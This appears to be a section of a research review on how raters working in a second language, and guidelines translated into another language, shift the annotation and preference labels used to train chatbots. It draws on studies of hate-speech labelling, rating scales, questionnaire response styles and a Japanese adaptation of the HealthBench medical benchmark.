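Keysar and colleagues ran each session entirely in one language. In their first experiment, Costa and colleagues used the assigned language even for the consent form and conversation with participants. Among raters, the closest match to these participants is a native Korean speaker who judges English responses under English guidelines. A native Korean speaker who judges Korean responses under English guidelines is a weaker match, because any insults or dangerous advice in the responses are in the rater's first language.

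If the effect comes from weaker emotion, English guidelines should do little harm in that second case, since the insult is still in Korean and keeps its emotional force. Much the same is true if the effect comes from social norms, as long as reading Korean brings Korean norms to mind. Loss of capacity could still matter if the rater has to justify the choice in English, as Wang and colleagues required. Extra deliberation might also carry over from reading English instructions to judging a Korean response, since Keysar and colleagues suggest that a more deliberate mode "could affect processing in general". Their experiments can't test this because they never varied the language of the instructions separately from that of the problem.

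For the same reason, translating the guidelines can achieve only a limited amount. If a Korean rater underreacts to rudeness in English responses, guidelines in Korean will not correct this, because the responses are still in English. For this problem, the developer would do better to hire native speakers of the response language.

Much of what raters judge has little to do with moral conflict. According to the overview, the effect tends to be absent when a task is emotionally neutral or depends mainly on numbers or logic. Dias Costa likewise cites six large studies that found no effect on three common reasoning errors, including judging a decision by its outcome. A rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule may misread the English, but the foreign-language effect gives no particular reason to expect a shift in judgment.

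Judging rudeness falls somewhere between applying a tax rule and deciding the footbridge dilemma, and the evidence on such judgments conflicts. In studies described in the overview, people judged everyday norm violations less harshly in a second language, but Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect on everyday moral judgments. Their estimate was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Converted to an odds ratio, it would move an even split to about 55 to 45. That shift would hardly matter for a single label, but reinforcement learning could amplify it.

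Raters also compare two responses, while most of these experiments ask for a verdict on one act. Finding every response equally less offensive would leave the comparison unchanged, but a weaker reaction to rudeness alone could reverse it. Take a pair in which Response A is more accurate but rude, and Response B is less accurate but polite. Suppose accuracy adds 1.0 to the reward gap in A's favor and rudeness subtracts 1.4. The gap is then

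d = 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4

and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 40% chance of winning. If the second language removes 30% of the penalty for rudeness, the gap becomes

d = 1.0 − 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.02

and A wins slightly more than half the time. Had the two responses been equally accurate, the polite one would have remained the favorite, with its chance of winning falling only from 80% to 73%. So a developer looking for the effect should examine pairs in which tone or safety competes with some other quality. A response that gives useful but dangerous instructions, set against a polite refusal, is an obvious candidate.

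Guidelines may protect against some of this. Participants who judged the footbridge dilemma had only their own sense of right and wrong, but a rater may have a written rule to mark down insults and can apply it without feeling insulted. The rule helps less when the offense is a matter of degree, as with a refusal that is a little too curt for a manager. Raters also judge many responses in succession, and practice might weaken the effect or fatigue might strengthen it. Costa and colleagues asked each person about no more than two dilemmas, so their results can't show how the effect changes over many judgments. Having bilingual raters label rude or hateful text in both of their languages would provide stronger evidence.

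## How second-language raters label text

If insults feel weaker in a second language, raters working in that language should label less text as abusive. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, looked for this effect by having bilingual people label the same comments in both of their languages. Other experiments compare native speakers with people who learned the language later. These experiments are most relevant to raters who judge English responses but did not grow up with English, because the text itself is in a second language.

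### The same comments in German and English

Abercrombie and colleagues recruited native German speakers who were fluent in English and asked them to label 96 reader comments from the Fox News website as hateful or not hateful. Half the comments were in the original English and half in a German translation. At least two weeks later, the same people labeled the same comments again, with half of them switched to the other language. Of the 30 people who signed up, 28 completed both rounds, and the researchers analyzed the labels from the 22 who also passed every attention check.

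When a comment switched language, 76.9% of labels matched, compared with 72.3% when the language stayed the same. The researchers had expected raters to change more labels when the language switched.

The gap amounts to about two comments per rater. Eight of the 22 raters showed the expected pattern, and if language made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time. The paper's analysis of individual comments also treats the switch as a property of the comment, which suggests that the same 48 comments switched for everyone. Those comments may have been easier to judge. The group is also small enough for one unusual rater to affect the results. Leaving out the least consistent rater, who repeated only 20% of their labels, would raise the overall match rate from 74.5% to about 77%.

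Even with more raters, match rates are a poor way to detect a shift in judgment. Suppose a rater calls a comment hateful with probability p when it is in German and q when it is in English, and that the first round does not influence the second. The chance that the two labels match is

German both times: p² + (1 − p)²

English both times: q² + (1 − q)²

One of each: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The average of the two same-language match rates is higher than the cross-language rate by (p − q)². If the rater calls the comment hateful 60% of the time in German and 50% in English, switching languages lowers the match rate by one percentage point. With 22 raters and 48 switched comments, that is about 11 labels out of 1,056. This experiment would almost certainly miss such a ten-point shift toward leniency, which would matter a great deal to anyone training a model on the labels.

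Comparing how often raters chose "hateful" in each language would be more direct. Abercrombie and colleagues do not report these rates, but they released all the labels, so other researchers could calculate them.

Raters read an English definition of hateful speech and two English examples, which appeared again on each of the 20 pages. The comments were in German or English, but the guidelines were always in English, so the experiment can't show whether German guidelines would have led to different labels. The repeated English text may also have made the two conditions more alike.

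### Native and non-native labels for personal attacks

A much larger dataset does show a difference, but between native and non-native English speakers. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled for personal attacks. For 2,547 of the comments, at least six raters had English as their first language and at least six did not. The researchers trained classifiers on the same comments with labels from native speakers, non-native speakers or a mixture of both, so only the source of the labels differed.

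The table gives each classifier's average F1 score over 20 training runs, each with a fresh random draw of raters. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of attacks it finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Labels used for training | F1 against native labels | F1 against non-native labels | F1 against mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
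| Non-native | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
| Mixed | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.772 |

Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels found more of the attacks than those trained on non-native speakers' labels, and were about as good at not flagging harmless comments. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that the non-native raters missed attacks that native speakers recognized. Either the foreign-language effect or a gap in vocabulary could explain this. A rater who doesn't know a slang insult will let it pass, even if they would find it offensive if they understood it.

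Classifiers trained on native raters' labels were better even at predicting non-native raters' labels, scoring 0.818 against 0.786 for classifiers trained on non-native labels. This is harder to explain, because if the non-native raters had consistently applied a more lenient standard, classifiers trained on their labels should have been best at predicting their other labels. The non-native labels may have been noisier, or those raters may have marked too few attacks in about 2,000 training comments for a classifier to learn from.

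The non-native raters agreed with one another slightly more than the native speakers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 against 0.46, but their labels produced weaker classifiers. Choosing the group with higher agreement would therefore have led to a weaker classifier.

In a statistical test, the probability of such a large difference between native and non-native classifiers arising by chance was 0.001. However, the test compared training runs that used the same comments and the same pool of raters, so the result is weak evidence of how a new group of raters would behave.

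The native and non-native raters may also have differed in age and education, both of which made a significant difference too. Classifiers trained on labels from people with at most a high school education scored 0.873 against mixed labels, while those trained on labels from people with more education scored 0.839. The language gap was larger, at 0.052, but the paper does not report matching native and non-native raters on education or age. If the non-native raters had more education, that could explain some of the apparent language effect.

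Raters' backgrounds can affect labels even when everyone works in English in the same country. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of Americans label the same online comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. All the raters were between 18 and 35 and had passed the same screening test, but the groups still differed significantly in how they labeled comments about identity. Non-native speakers on crowdwork platforms often also come from other countries and may have different ideas about what counts as an attack.

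### Language learners and questions with a right answer

In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested 36 people learning English, Korean or Indonesian. The learners decided whether a review was positive, judged whether one sentence followed from another, marked names in a text, and found the answer to a question in a passage. All four tasks had existing reference answers. Half the learners could use a dictionary, and the rest saw a machine translation beside the text.

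Native speakers got 8.53 out of 10 questions right on average, compared with 7.72 for learners with a dictionary and 7.31 for learners with a translation. The learners took between six and seven minutes to answer ten questions, while native speakers took about four.

Much of the gap between learners and native speakers disappeared when Yoo and colleagues took a majority vote. At their individual accuracy, the learners would each have made about 30 mistakes in 120 questions, and the native speakers about 18. Voting reduced the learners' mistakes by more than a quarter, to 21.5, but left the native speakers' roughly unchanged at 19. These comparisons are rough because two of the tasks gave partial credit.

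The learners also seem to have had an advantage in the vote, because their total pools the dictionary and translation groups. That gave them six voters per question, compared with three native speakers for each language. When only three learners voted, they averaged about 22 errors with a dictionary and 23 with a translation. Those averages are still close to the native speakers' total, so a developer could reasonably pay for a few extra learners where native speakers are hard to find.

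Voting could not help where every learner made the same mistake. One Indonesian question asked for a community's *ajaran yang dipercayai*, literally the "teachings believed by" it, which in context means its religion. All the native speakers found the answer, but none of the learners did. Yoo and colleagues attribute such failures to phrases whose meaning depends on cultural knowledge. These shared errors may be more common when raters judge a chatbot's advice about dealing with a manager than when they answer a factual question about a passage.

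More proficiency helped only up to the intermediate level. Advanced learners did no better overall than intermediate ones, and they scored below native speakers on all four tasks. On reviews, the task closest to judging tone, advanced learners got 8.43 out of 10 right and native speakers got 9.00. With so few people at each level, though, the lack of improvement from intermediate to advanced may be due to chance.

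Second-language raters can label text more accurately than native speakers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the English word "they" was singular or plural. Local students with expertise in English, who had learned it as a second language, were right 80.8% of the time. Native speakers recruited through a crowdwork platform were right about 69% of the time, whether or not they described themselves as language experts. The students may have done better because of their training or because they took more care. In either case, a developer that selects raters only by first language could reject its best ones.

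Yoo and colleagues also tested what a model would learn from learners' labels. They had too few real labels, so they took 10,000 existing examples for each task and changed some of the labels to imitate the learners' mistakes. Models trained on these reached about 94% of the performance of models trained on the reference labels. But the method only reproduced how often learners confused one category with another, such as positive with negative, and assigned the errors to examples at random. If real learners all misread the same idiom, their errors would be concentrated in the examples that contain it, and a model could learn the misreading. The simulation left out these concentrated errors, which do the most damage.

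### Tone and taste

Tasks with a right answer test whether raters understand a text, and a dictionary can fill many of the gaps in their understanding. It is less useful for judging how a sentence comes across. A learner can look up each word in a refusal but probably won't find out that the whole refusal is too curt to send to a manager. Yoo and colleagues also excluded anything potentially toxic or controversial from their material, which spared their participants but removed much of the text where an emotional effect of language would be most likely.

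*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) shows how much judgments of coherence and fluency can differ. Estonian annotators read customer service dialogues written by language models and mostly found them logical, but they also found them too formal and full of phrases that seemed to come from English. One comment compared the writing to that of a "B2 level speaker, not a native" (B2 is upper-intermediate). A rater with B2 Estonian could have confirmed that the dialogues made sense, but might well have found the style normal. The annotators agreed only moderately about both coherence and fluency, so even people who know the language well can differ about fluency.

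Preferences may also change with the language even when understanding does not. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), bilingual people chose between charts with different amounts of explanatory text. They generally preferred more text when it was in English and less when it was in their native language. They understood the charts best with full text in every language, so better understanding does not explain why they preferred less text in their native language. Participants who thought about technical subjects in English had a stronger preference for English text. Similar preferences could lead raters to reward a long answer in English and mark down the same answer in Korean. However, the experiment used charts, and people may want different things from a chatbot.

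### Labeling from a translation

Some projects translate the text so that raters can avoid the second language. Yoo and colleagues' results suggest that how well this works depends on the translation. People learning English scored higher with a machine translation (7.84) than with a dictionary (7.21). The dictionary was better for Korean (7.77 to 7.11) and Indonesian (8.14 to 7.05).

A Korean film reviewer wrote that the story was difficult but worth watching, with no punctuation between the two remarks. The machine translation, "Story is difficult to see", lost the praise and misled the learners, who labeled the review negative although the reference label was positive. Translation systems have improved a lot since then, so errors this crude are probably less common now.

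*Pushback in a Haystack* is a recent test that used a better translation system, Gemini 3.5 Flash. A lead annotator worked from English translations of chatbot responses and labeled phrases as refutation, indirect disagreement, praise or confirmation. Two native speakers each of German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba then checked 200 lines in their language and corrected the labels.

It was "not common" for both native speakers to overrule the lead annotator, and it happened more in German and Chinese than in the other languages. The German speakers, for example, disagreed with a label on a line that called the user's idea "surprising" (*überraschend*). In Hindi and Yoruba, the joint corrections fixed mistakes by the lead annotator, such as overlooking a phrase. A second reviewer might have caught those without knowing either language.

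The low number of corrections may make the translations look better than they were, because the native speakers had already seen the lead annotator's labels. Their agreement with each other hints at this influence. The two English annotators, who had learned to apply the labels independently, reached a kappa of 0.82, while the Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba pairs, who started from existing labels, reached between 0.87 and 0.89. The German pair was an exception, at 0.80. A cleaner test would have some native speakers label the original text without seeing any earlier labels.

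Reusing labels after translation carries a similar risk. The German comments in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment came from a translated dataset that kept the labels of the English originals. The bilingual raters' majority view matched those labels on 74.0% of the English comments but only 68.9% of the German ones. German was the raters' first language, so weak comprehension is unlikely to explain the difference. Abercrombie and colleagues suspect that translation made some comments more ambiguous.

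### Preferences between responses

No published study appears to have compared how first- and second-language raters choose between two chatbot responses. Researchers who collect such preferences often assume that native speakers are the right raters, as in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, so they have no second-language raters for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), which examines why chatbots overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward first compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one with preference training and one without, to find words that became more common after training. They then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts written by a language model. The abstracts in each pair covered the same subject and were similar in length, but one contained many of these words and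 the other contained few.

Because AI companies often hire raters in lower-income countries, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is an official or widely used language. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. People chose the abstract with more words typical of chatbots 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. Reinforcement learning could amplify this preference. The result fits the idea that raters' tastes helped to put these words into chatbots' writing.

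Juzek and Ward's study does not show that the participants' preference for certain words comes from working in a second language. It had no comparison group of native speakers in, say, Britain or the United States, who might like the same words just as much. Many of the participants may also have used English since childhood.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found no significant overall preference among 201 people in India. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to prefer the other abstract, perhaps because the word was already known as a sign of AI writing. The later experiment left out "delve" and other notorious words, which may be why it found a preference. The 2024 paper also suggests that rushed raters treat certain words as a sign of quality because this is quicker than judging the content. Raters working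 in a second language might have more reason to do this, since reading takes them longer, but neither experiment tested that.

Any such effect would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary inconsistency of preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons, although neither the responses nor the language had changed. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which raters had called one response "much better". This filter reduces noise in the test, but it also removes the close comparisons, where a modest language effect would be most likely to change a rater's choice.

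## How second-language raters use scoring criteria and rating scales

A rater who fully understands both responses may still read a label such as "very helpful" or "slightly rude" differently in English than in their first language. Language testers have studied a similar problem by comparing native and non-native English speakers who mark the same essays or interviews. Survey researchers give people the same questions in a first or second language, which comes closer to changing only the language of the guidelines.

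### Native and non-native examiners

Examiners who learned English as a second language are not consistently harsher or more lenient than native speakers. Bogorevich, in *Raters of L2 Speaking Performance*, cites four studies in which non-native speakers marked more severely, one in which native speakers did, and two that found no difference. Rao and Liu, in *An investigation into native and non-native teachers' assessment of Chinese students' English*, report that native English-speaking teachers in China gave higher scores to all the essays than non-native teachers did.

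Severity alone would do little harm to preference labels, because it doesn't change the order of the responses. Differences in what native and second-language raters care about would matter more, and there is some evidence of such differences. Schmitt asked teachers in Japan how serious various mistakes in student compositions were, in *Comparing Native and Nonnative Teachers' Evaluations of Error Seriousness*. The Japanese teachers tended to judge grammatical errors more harshly than their native-speaking colleagues did, and some named grammatical accuracy as their main criterion.

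Groups of raters can differ in this way even when their scores are equal. In *Judgments of oral proficiency by non-native and native English speaking teacher raters*, Zhang and Elder (2011) asked whether the two groups have different ideas of what good spoken English is. Bogorevich reports that they found qualitative differences between the groups but no quantitative difference.

As an invented example, suppose Essay X earns 5 for grammar and 3 for ideas, while Essay Y earns 3 for grammar and 5 for ideas. One examiner gives grammar 70% of the weight, and the other gives ideas 70%:

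Grammar first: X = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 and Y = 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6

Ideas first: X = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6 and Y = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4

Both examiners give an average score of 4.0, so an exam board that checked only for severity would find nothing wrong, even though the examiners would give the pair opposite preference labels.

A rater's first language is only one part of their background. *Ratings of L2 Oral Performance in English*, a dissertation on how students judge the accented speech of international teaching assistants, attributes about 20% to 30% of the variance in proficiency ratings to the raters' backgrounds. These covered native-speaker status, teaching experience, contact with non-native speakers and bad experiences in earlier courses. Measurable features of the speech, especially fluency, accounted for 60% to 70%. Training in cultural sensitivity reduced the influence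 of raters' biases on their ratings of teaching ability, so a developer might be able to correct some background effects without replacing its raters.

These studies can't isolate the effect of the guidelines. The non-native examiners were judging English, so they may have differed from native speakers in their understanding of the work they were scoring, rather than of the criteria. In Schmitt's survey, the two groups also held different jobs. And chatbots make few grammatical errors, so a rater who is strict about grammar would have little to penalize in their responses.

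### Why second-language labels can raise scores

People answer a rating question partly by comparing what they feel with the labels at the ends of the scale. Someone who is fairly happy will choose a lower number if the top label is "ecstatic" than if it is "pleased".

*Bilingualism and the Emotional Intensity of Advertising Language* (Puntoni, de Langhe and van Osselaer, 2009) reports five experiments in which bilingual consumers tended to perceive text such as slogans as more emotional in their native language, in line with the research on taboo words. In *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research* (2011), de Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues reasoned that weaker words in the rating scale should raise ratings. If "very happy" feels milder in English than in a rater's native language, the same amount of happiness seems closer to "very happy" and gets a higher rating.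 The paper calls this the anchor contraction effect, where "anchors" are the labels that give a scale its meaning.

A simplified formula shows how this might work for a rater who scores rudeness from 1 ("not at all rude") to 5 ("very rude"). Let x be how rude the response feels and a be how strong the top label feels. The score is then

s = 1 + 4x / a

Suppose the label has a strength of 10 in Korean and the response feels like a 5, which gives a score of 3. If the English label has a strength of only 8, the same response scores 3.5. But if the response is also in English, it may feel a fifth weaker, at 4, which brings the score back to 3.

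De Langhe and colleagues tested the effect in nine experiments with more than 1,000 people in total. In one, 120 people in Brussels who spoke Dutch, French and English tasted a chocolate and rated their emotional reactions on scales in Dutch or French. About half had grown up speaking Dutch and the other half French. Ratings averaged 3.36 out of 7 on second-language scales and 3.02 on first-language scales. Because each language was the first for some participants and the second for others, a difference in strength between the Dutch and French words can't explain the gap.

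The evidence that weaker labels cause the effect is less complete. Dutch students rated the emotions in a wordless animated film higher on English scales than on Dutch ones, and the gap was larger for emotions whose Dutch names felt much stronger than the English ones, but this pattern is based on only ten emotions. In another experiment, students rated how happy an advertising image made them, and those using English gave ratings 0.83 points higher. After the researchers accounted for how strong each student found the phrase "feeling happy", the gap was still 0.66. Either something else contributes to the effect or the measure of strength was too crude to capture the full influence of weaker labels.

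The effect seems to be limited to emotional questions. When 74 students rated an armchair from "I hate it" to "I love it", answers averaged 2.03 points from the midpoint for those using English and 1.39 for those using Dutch. On a scale from "poorly made" to "well made", the language made no significant difference. Ratings of a response's accuracy should therefore be less affected than ratings of its offensiveness.

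Two common features of rubrics did not prevent the effect. It was no smaller when every point on the scale had a description than when only the two ends did. It also appeared when the emotional word was in the question and the scale ran only from "not at all" to "very". A developer therefore couldn't avoid it just by replacing "very rude" with a number if the criterion still asked how rude the response was.

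### Changing the language of the instructions

One of these experiments varied the language of the instructions separately from the language of the text, as a test of guideline language should. De Langhe and colleagues showed 155 people at a Dutch university six invented advertisements, three in Dutch and three in English. Half the participants read the instructions and rating scales in Dutch and the other half in English. They rated each advertisement from 1 to 9 for how emotional, informative and good it was. The four combinations are the same as those for a preference label:

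| Language of instructions and scales | Language of advertisement | Emotional | Informative | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (first) | Dutch (first) | 4.55 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| English (second) | Dutch (first) | 4.91 | 5.30 | 4.96 |
| Dutch (first) | English (second) | 4.10 | 4.99 | 5.22 |
| English (second) | English (second) | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.35 |

English instructions and scales raised the emotional ratings, while English advertisements lowered them. The two effects nearly canceled out when everything was in English, where the average rating was 4.66, compared with 4.55 when everything was in Dutch. A developer that compared an all-Korean project with an all-English one might therefore find no difference in emotional ratings and wrongly conclude that the guideline language has no effect.

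Dutch advertisements judged in English received the highest emotional ratings. A Korean rater who judges Korean responses under English guidelines is in the same situation. If a Korean insult keeps its full force for this rater while the English label feels weaker, the rater might score the insult as more insulting than they would under Korean guidelines.

Ratings of how good or informative the advertisements were did not shift overall with the language of the instructions. This is reassuring, because preference labels usually depend on such judgments. However, people gave somewhat higher quality ratings when the instructions and the advertisement were in the same language. The researchers had not predicted this, and it was barely statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it should rarely affect a choice between two Korean responses, because English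 instructions would lower both scores.

The experiment changed the instructions and the scale labels together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Its instructions were also much simpler than a rater's guidelines, which may define a dozen terms and explain what to do when they conflict. Participants could hardly have misunderstood "good" or "informative", and the Dutch words for "emotional" and "informative" are almost identical to the English ones. De Langhe and colleagues thought this similarity made their test of the anchor contraction effect more demanding, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about misreadings.

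Frances, Pueyo and colleagues (2020) did not find this effect in *Interpreting Foreign Smiles*. They had native Spanish speakers rate photographs of faces that ranged in six steps from happy to sad. Half the raters worked in Spanish and half in English. In two experiments, with 84 and 130 people, working in English did not raise or lower the ratings overall. It also did not produce the shift toward the two ends of the scale that anchor contraction would predict.

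The task may have hidden an effect, because participants could match the six levels of emotion to the six labels in order without considering how strong "extremely happy" felt. Judging someone else's expression also differs from reporting one's own reaction, although the Dutch students who watched the film were rating the characters' emotions too. The null result is still hard to reconcile with the theory. If labels feel weaker because people have less experience with a language, the Spanish speakers should have shown the larger effect, since they rated their English reading at about 7 out of 10, while the Dutch students were on courses taught partly or entirely in English.

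### Why answers in English can be milder

Research on international questionnaires suggests that answering in a second language might draw people toward the middle of a scale. The management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing studies response styles, which are habits of answering that do not depend on the question, such as agreeing with whatever it proposes or avoiding the ends of the scale.

These habits differ between countries. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarizes a 2006 study of 26 countries in which respondents in Japan were the least likely to agree and the most likely to choose the middle option. Respondents in India and Malaysia agreed more often and used the extremes more. If raters have the same habits, a Japanese rater could give a response a 3 and an Indian rater could give it a 5, even if they agree on how good it is.

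For *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, Harzing (2005) surveyed 3,419 students in 24 countries about their values, their ideal jobs and how they chose courses. Half the students in each country received the questions in English and half in their native language. Answers differed less between countries in English than in the native languages on 64 of the 68 questions, and the reduction was statistically significant on 58 of them. The differences shrank even on the questions about courses, which Harzing had included as a neutral comparison.

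Two explanations fit this result. One is cultural accommodation, in which people unconsciously adapt their answers to the culture they associate with the language. If students everywhere moved a little toward the values of English-speaking countries, their answers would become more alike. The other is that people choose neutral answers when they lack confidence in the language. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) supports the second explanation with a finding from the 2006 study that people with better English used the ends of the scale more and the middle less.

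Choosing ratings near the middle of the scale only weakens the preference a rater expresses, but adapting to the culture they associate with the guidelines' language may change which response they prefer. For instance, English guidelines might lead a Korean rater to judge a refusal to a manager by what they take to be American manners.

Some evidence suggests that fence-sitting does not fully explain the differences between people answering in English and those answering in their native language. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, Harzing (2004) analyzed answers to a similar questionnaire in 14 countries after expressing each answer relative to the person's other answers, which removes much of the effect of scale use. The English and native-language groups still differed significantly in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values, but in only 5 of 21 about choosing courses. The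 first figure may be too high because Harzing tested only comparisons in which the native-language group already differed from British students. Some of those groups would have differed by chance, which would also make them more likely to differ from their English-language counterparts.

### When a shift changes the winner

Anchor contraction should make answers in a second language stronger and fence-sitting should make them milder, but the two effects were mostly studied with different kinds of questions. De Langhe and colleagues found their effect on emotional questions, while Harzing asked about values, jobs and courses. Fence-sitting should have moved the English ratings of how well made the armchair was toward the midpoint. There was no measurable shift, but those students probably had little reason to doubt their English.

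The predictions do conflict when a less fluent rater scores an emotional criterion. Anchor contraction would push the score away from neutral, while a lack of confidence would pull it back. The two could cancel out, which might explain why Frances and colleagues found no effect, but it is also possible that neither was present.

How the rater combines the criteria determines whether any of this changes a preference. In the dinner invitation example, suppose raters score the blunt Response A and the warmer Response B from 1 to 5 for clarity and warmth, and the response with the higher average wins. The first row of the table gives invented scores under Korean guidelines, averaged over many raters. The other rows show how different shifts would change those scores.

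| Scoring | A: clarity, warmth | A: average | B: clarity, warmth | B: average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean guidelines | 4.5, 2.0 | 3.25 | 3.4, 3.0 | 3.20 | A |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 5.0, 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.9, 3.5 | 3.70 | A |
| Every score moves 20% closer to 3 | 4.2, 2.2 | 3.20 | 3.32, 3.0 | 3.16 | A |
| Warmth alone moves 20% closer to 3 | 4.5, 2.2 | 3.35 | 3.4, 3.0 | 3.20 | A |
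| Warmth alone stretches by 25% | 4.5, 2.25 | 3.38 | 3.4, 3.5 | 3.45 | B |

If raters raise every score by the same amount, A stays ahead by the same margin. If they move every score toward the middle of the scale, A stays ahead by slightly less. If they do this only for warmth, because it is harder to judge in English, A's lead grows. Anchor contraction puts B ahead. It affects only the warmth scores, because "warm" is an emotional word and "clear" is not. It stretches each warmth score's distance above 1, so B gains more because its warmth score is higher.

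The 25% stretch is realistic. In experiments by de Langhe and colleagues, second-language scales raised emotional ratings by between about 14% and 46%, measured from the neutral end or midpoint of each scale. But the reversal also requires higher scores to rise by more than lower ones, which may not always happen. In one experiment, average ratings of happiness and sadness both rose by 0.84 points, although sadness started much lower. If A and B gained the same amount on warmth, A would still win. The example also starts with a very close contest, and a clear winner would still win after any of these shifts.

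### Comparisons and other remedies

Asking raters to choose between responses removes some of these problems, because raters who have to pick a winner can't agree with everything or stay in the middle. Harzing and colleagues compared rating with ranking by asking students in 20 countries to rate statements about work and to rank their three favorite solutions to problems at work. When the researchers grouped countries by their ratings, the United States came out closest to Malaysia, Turkey and Thailand. When they used the rankings, it came out closest to Ireland, Canada and Britain. The second grouping is more plausible, which suggests that the ratings partly measured response styles.

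It is less certain that ranking also protects against the effect of language. In the 16 countries used for that comparison, English significantly reduced the differences between countries on only 25% of the ranked items, compared with 69% of items rated on a seven-point scale. But the average reduction was almost the same, at 31% for ranking and 32% for rating. The ranked and rated questions also covered different topics. A forced choice prevents neutral answers, but raters can still adopt different standards in English.

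Response styles can affect the data again when projects also collect scores or the strength of a preference, as Wang and colleagues did. The multilingual labels in that dataset cluster near the middle of the scale, and one possible reason is that raters have a habit of choosing middle options.

For emotional criteria, de Langhe and colleagues found that simple visual cues could remove the language effect. Without cues, students rated the emotions in the animated film at 2.52 out of 4 on English scales and 2.04 on Dutch ones. With happy or sad faces of increasing intensity added to the scale, the averages were 2.21 and 2.22. Red circles of increasing intensity worked equally well on a scale of how emotional an image was. In a rubric, sample responses for each score might have the same effect by showing raters how rude "very rude" is meant to be.

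Removing verbal labels from a rating scale altogether may make ratings less accurate. Frances and colleagues also had participants rate faces on a scale made only of shades of gray, and the participants judged the faces happier than they did with verbal labels. A face that was 60% sad and 40% happy should have scored about −0.5, but it scored about −0.3 with labels and +0.1 with shades of gray.

De Langhe and colleagues think it is best to give everyone a scale in their native language, but the translated labels must then be as strong as the originals. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the strength of the English words "good" and "very good" at 74 and 87. The equivalent Japanese labels scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese "good" was rated stronger than the English "very good".

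## What changes when a scoring rubric is translated

A translator has to get more than the strength of the labels right. A rubric can go wrong in a new language in three ways, and the first is a simple mistake. In *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) machine-translated task instructions from English into Japanese to test language models. The translation left out a number, and the models did much worse at the task. A bilingual reviewer can catch such errors by comparing the two texts.

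A word in a rubric may have no exact equivalent in the raters' language. If an English rubric says that responses should be "friendly", a Korean translator has to choose between *chinjeolhan*, which is closer to kind and helpful, and *chingeunhan*, which suggests the familiarity of a friend. Raters who read the second word might prefer a chattier response. Neither translation is wrong, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would accept either.

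Even a perfectly translated criterion fails if it assumes another country's institutions, as Hisada and colleagues argue for medicine. Their project also has the best evidence of how much this matters.

### The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each one, with positive points for what a good answer should contain and negative points for errors and dangers. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned.

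Hisada and colleagues prepared two Japanese versions of 79 of these conversations, all of them consultations with patients or other members of the public. For the first version, GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and their 1,030 criteria without adapting them. For the second, it searched the web for Japanese guidelines, drug information and services, then drafted changes with citations. Five specialist physicians, who divided the cases among themselves, accepted the model's draft for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and wrote their own text for 4.4%.

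Two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing where each criterion's text had come from. They both approved 93.6% of the criteria, and a group centered on the project's own physicians settled the rest. The final version has 1,022 criteria. These approval rates may overstate the quality of the model's drafts, since the specialists saw them before deciding and may have accepted wording they would not have chosen.

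Much of the work involved replacing names, such as swapping American blood pressure categories for Japanese ones. But a simple replacement can make a criterion worse. In a case Hisada and colleagues used to brief the physicians, replacing a foreign cough syrup with a Japanese one would have made the criterion penalize a true statement, because the two products have different ingredients. The reviewers also found five criteria that only looked localized. In one, the model had inserted a Japanese institution's name, but the service the criterion described does not exist in Japan.

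The physicians also split criteria that combined several requirements, deleted duplicates and changed the points. Hisada and colleagues conclude that changes like these need a specialist. But they told the model in the prompt not to delete, merge or split criteria or change the points, so they did not test whether the model could make these changes.

### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Eighteen language models answered each conversation three times, and an LLM judge scored the answers under both rubrics. The average score rose only from 0.424 under the translated rubric to 0.451 under the localized one, and the models stayed in roughly the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.817. Of the 153 pairs of models, 14 changed order. In one pair, a model with extra training on Japanese medical texts led GPT-6.1-Sol by 0.02 under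 the translated rubric but trailed it by 0.06 under the localized one.

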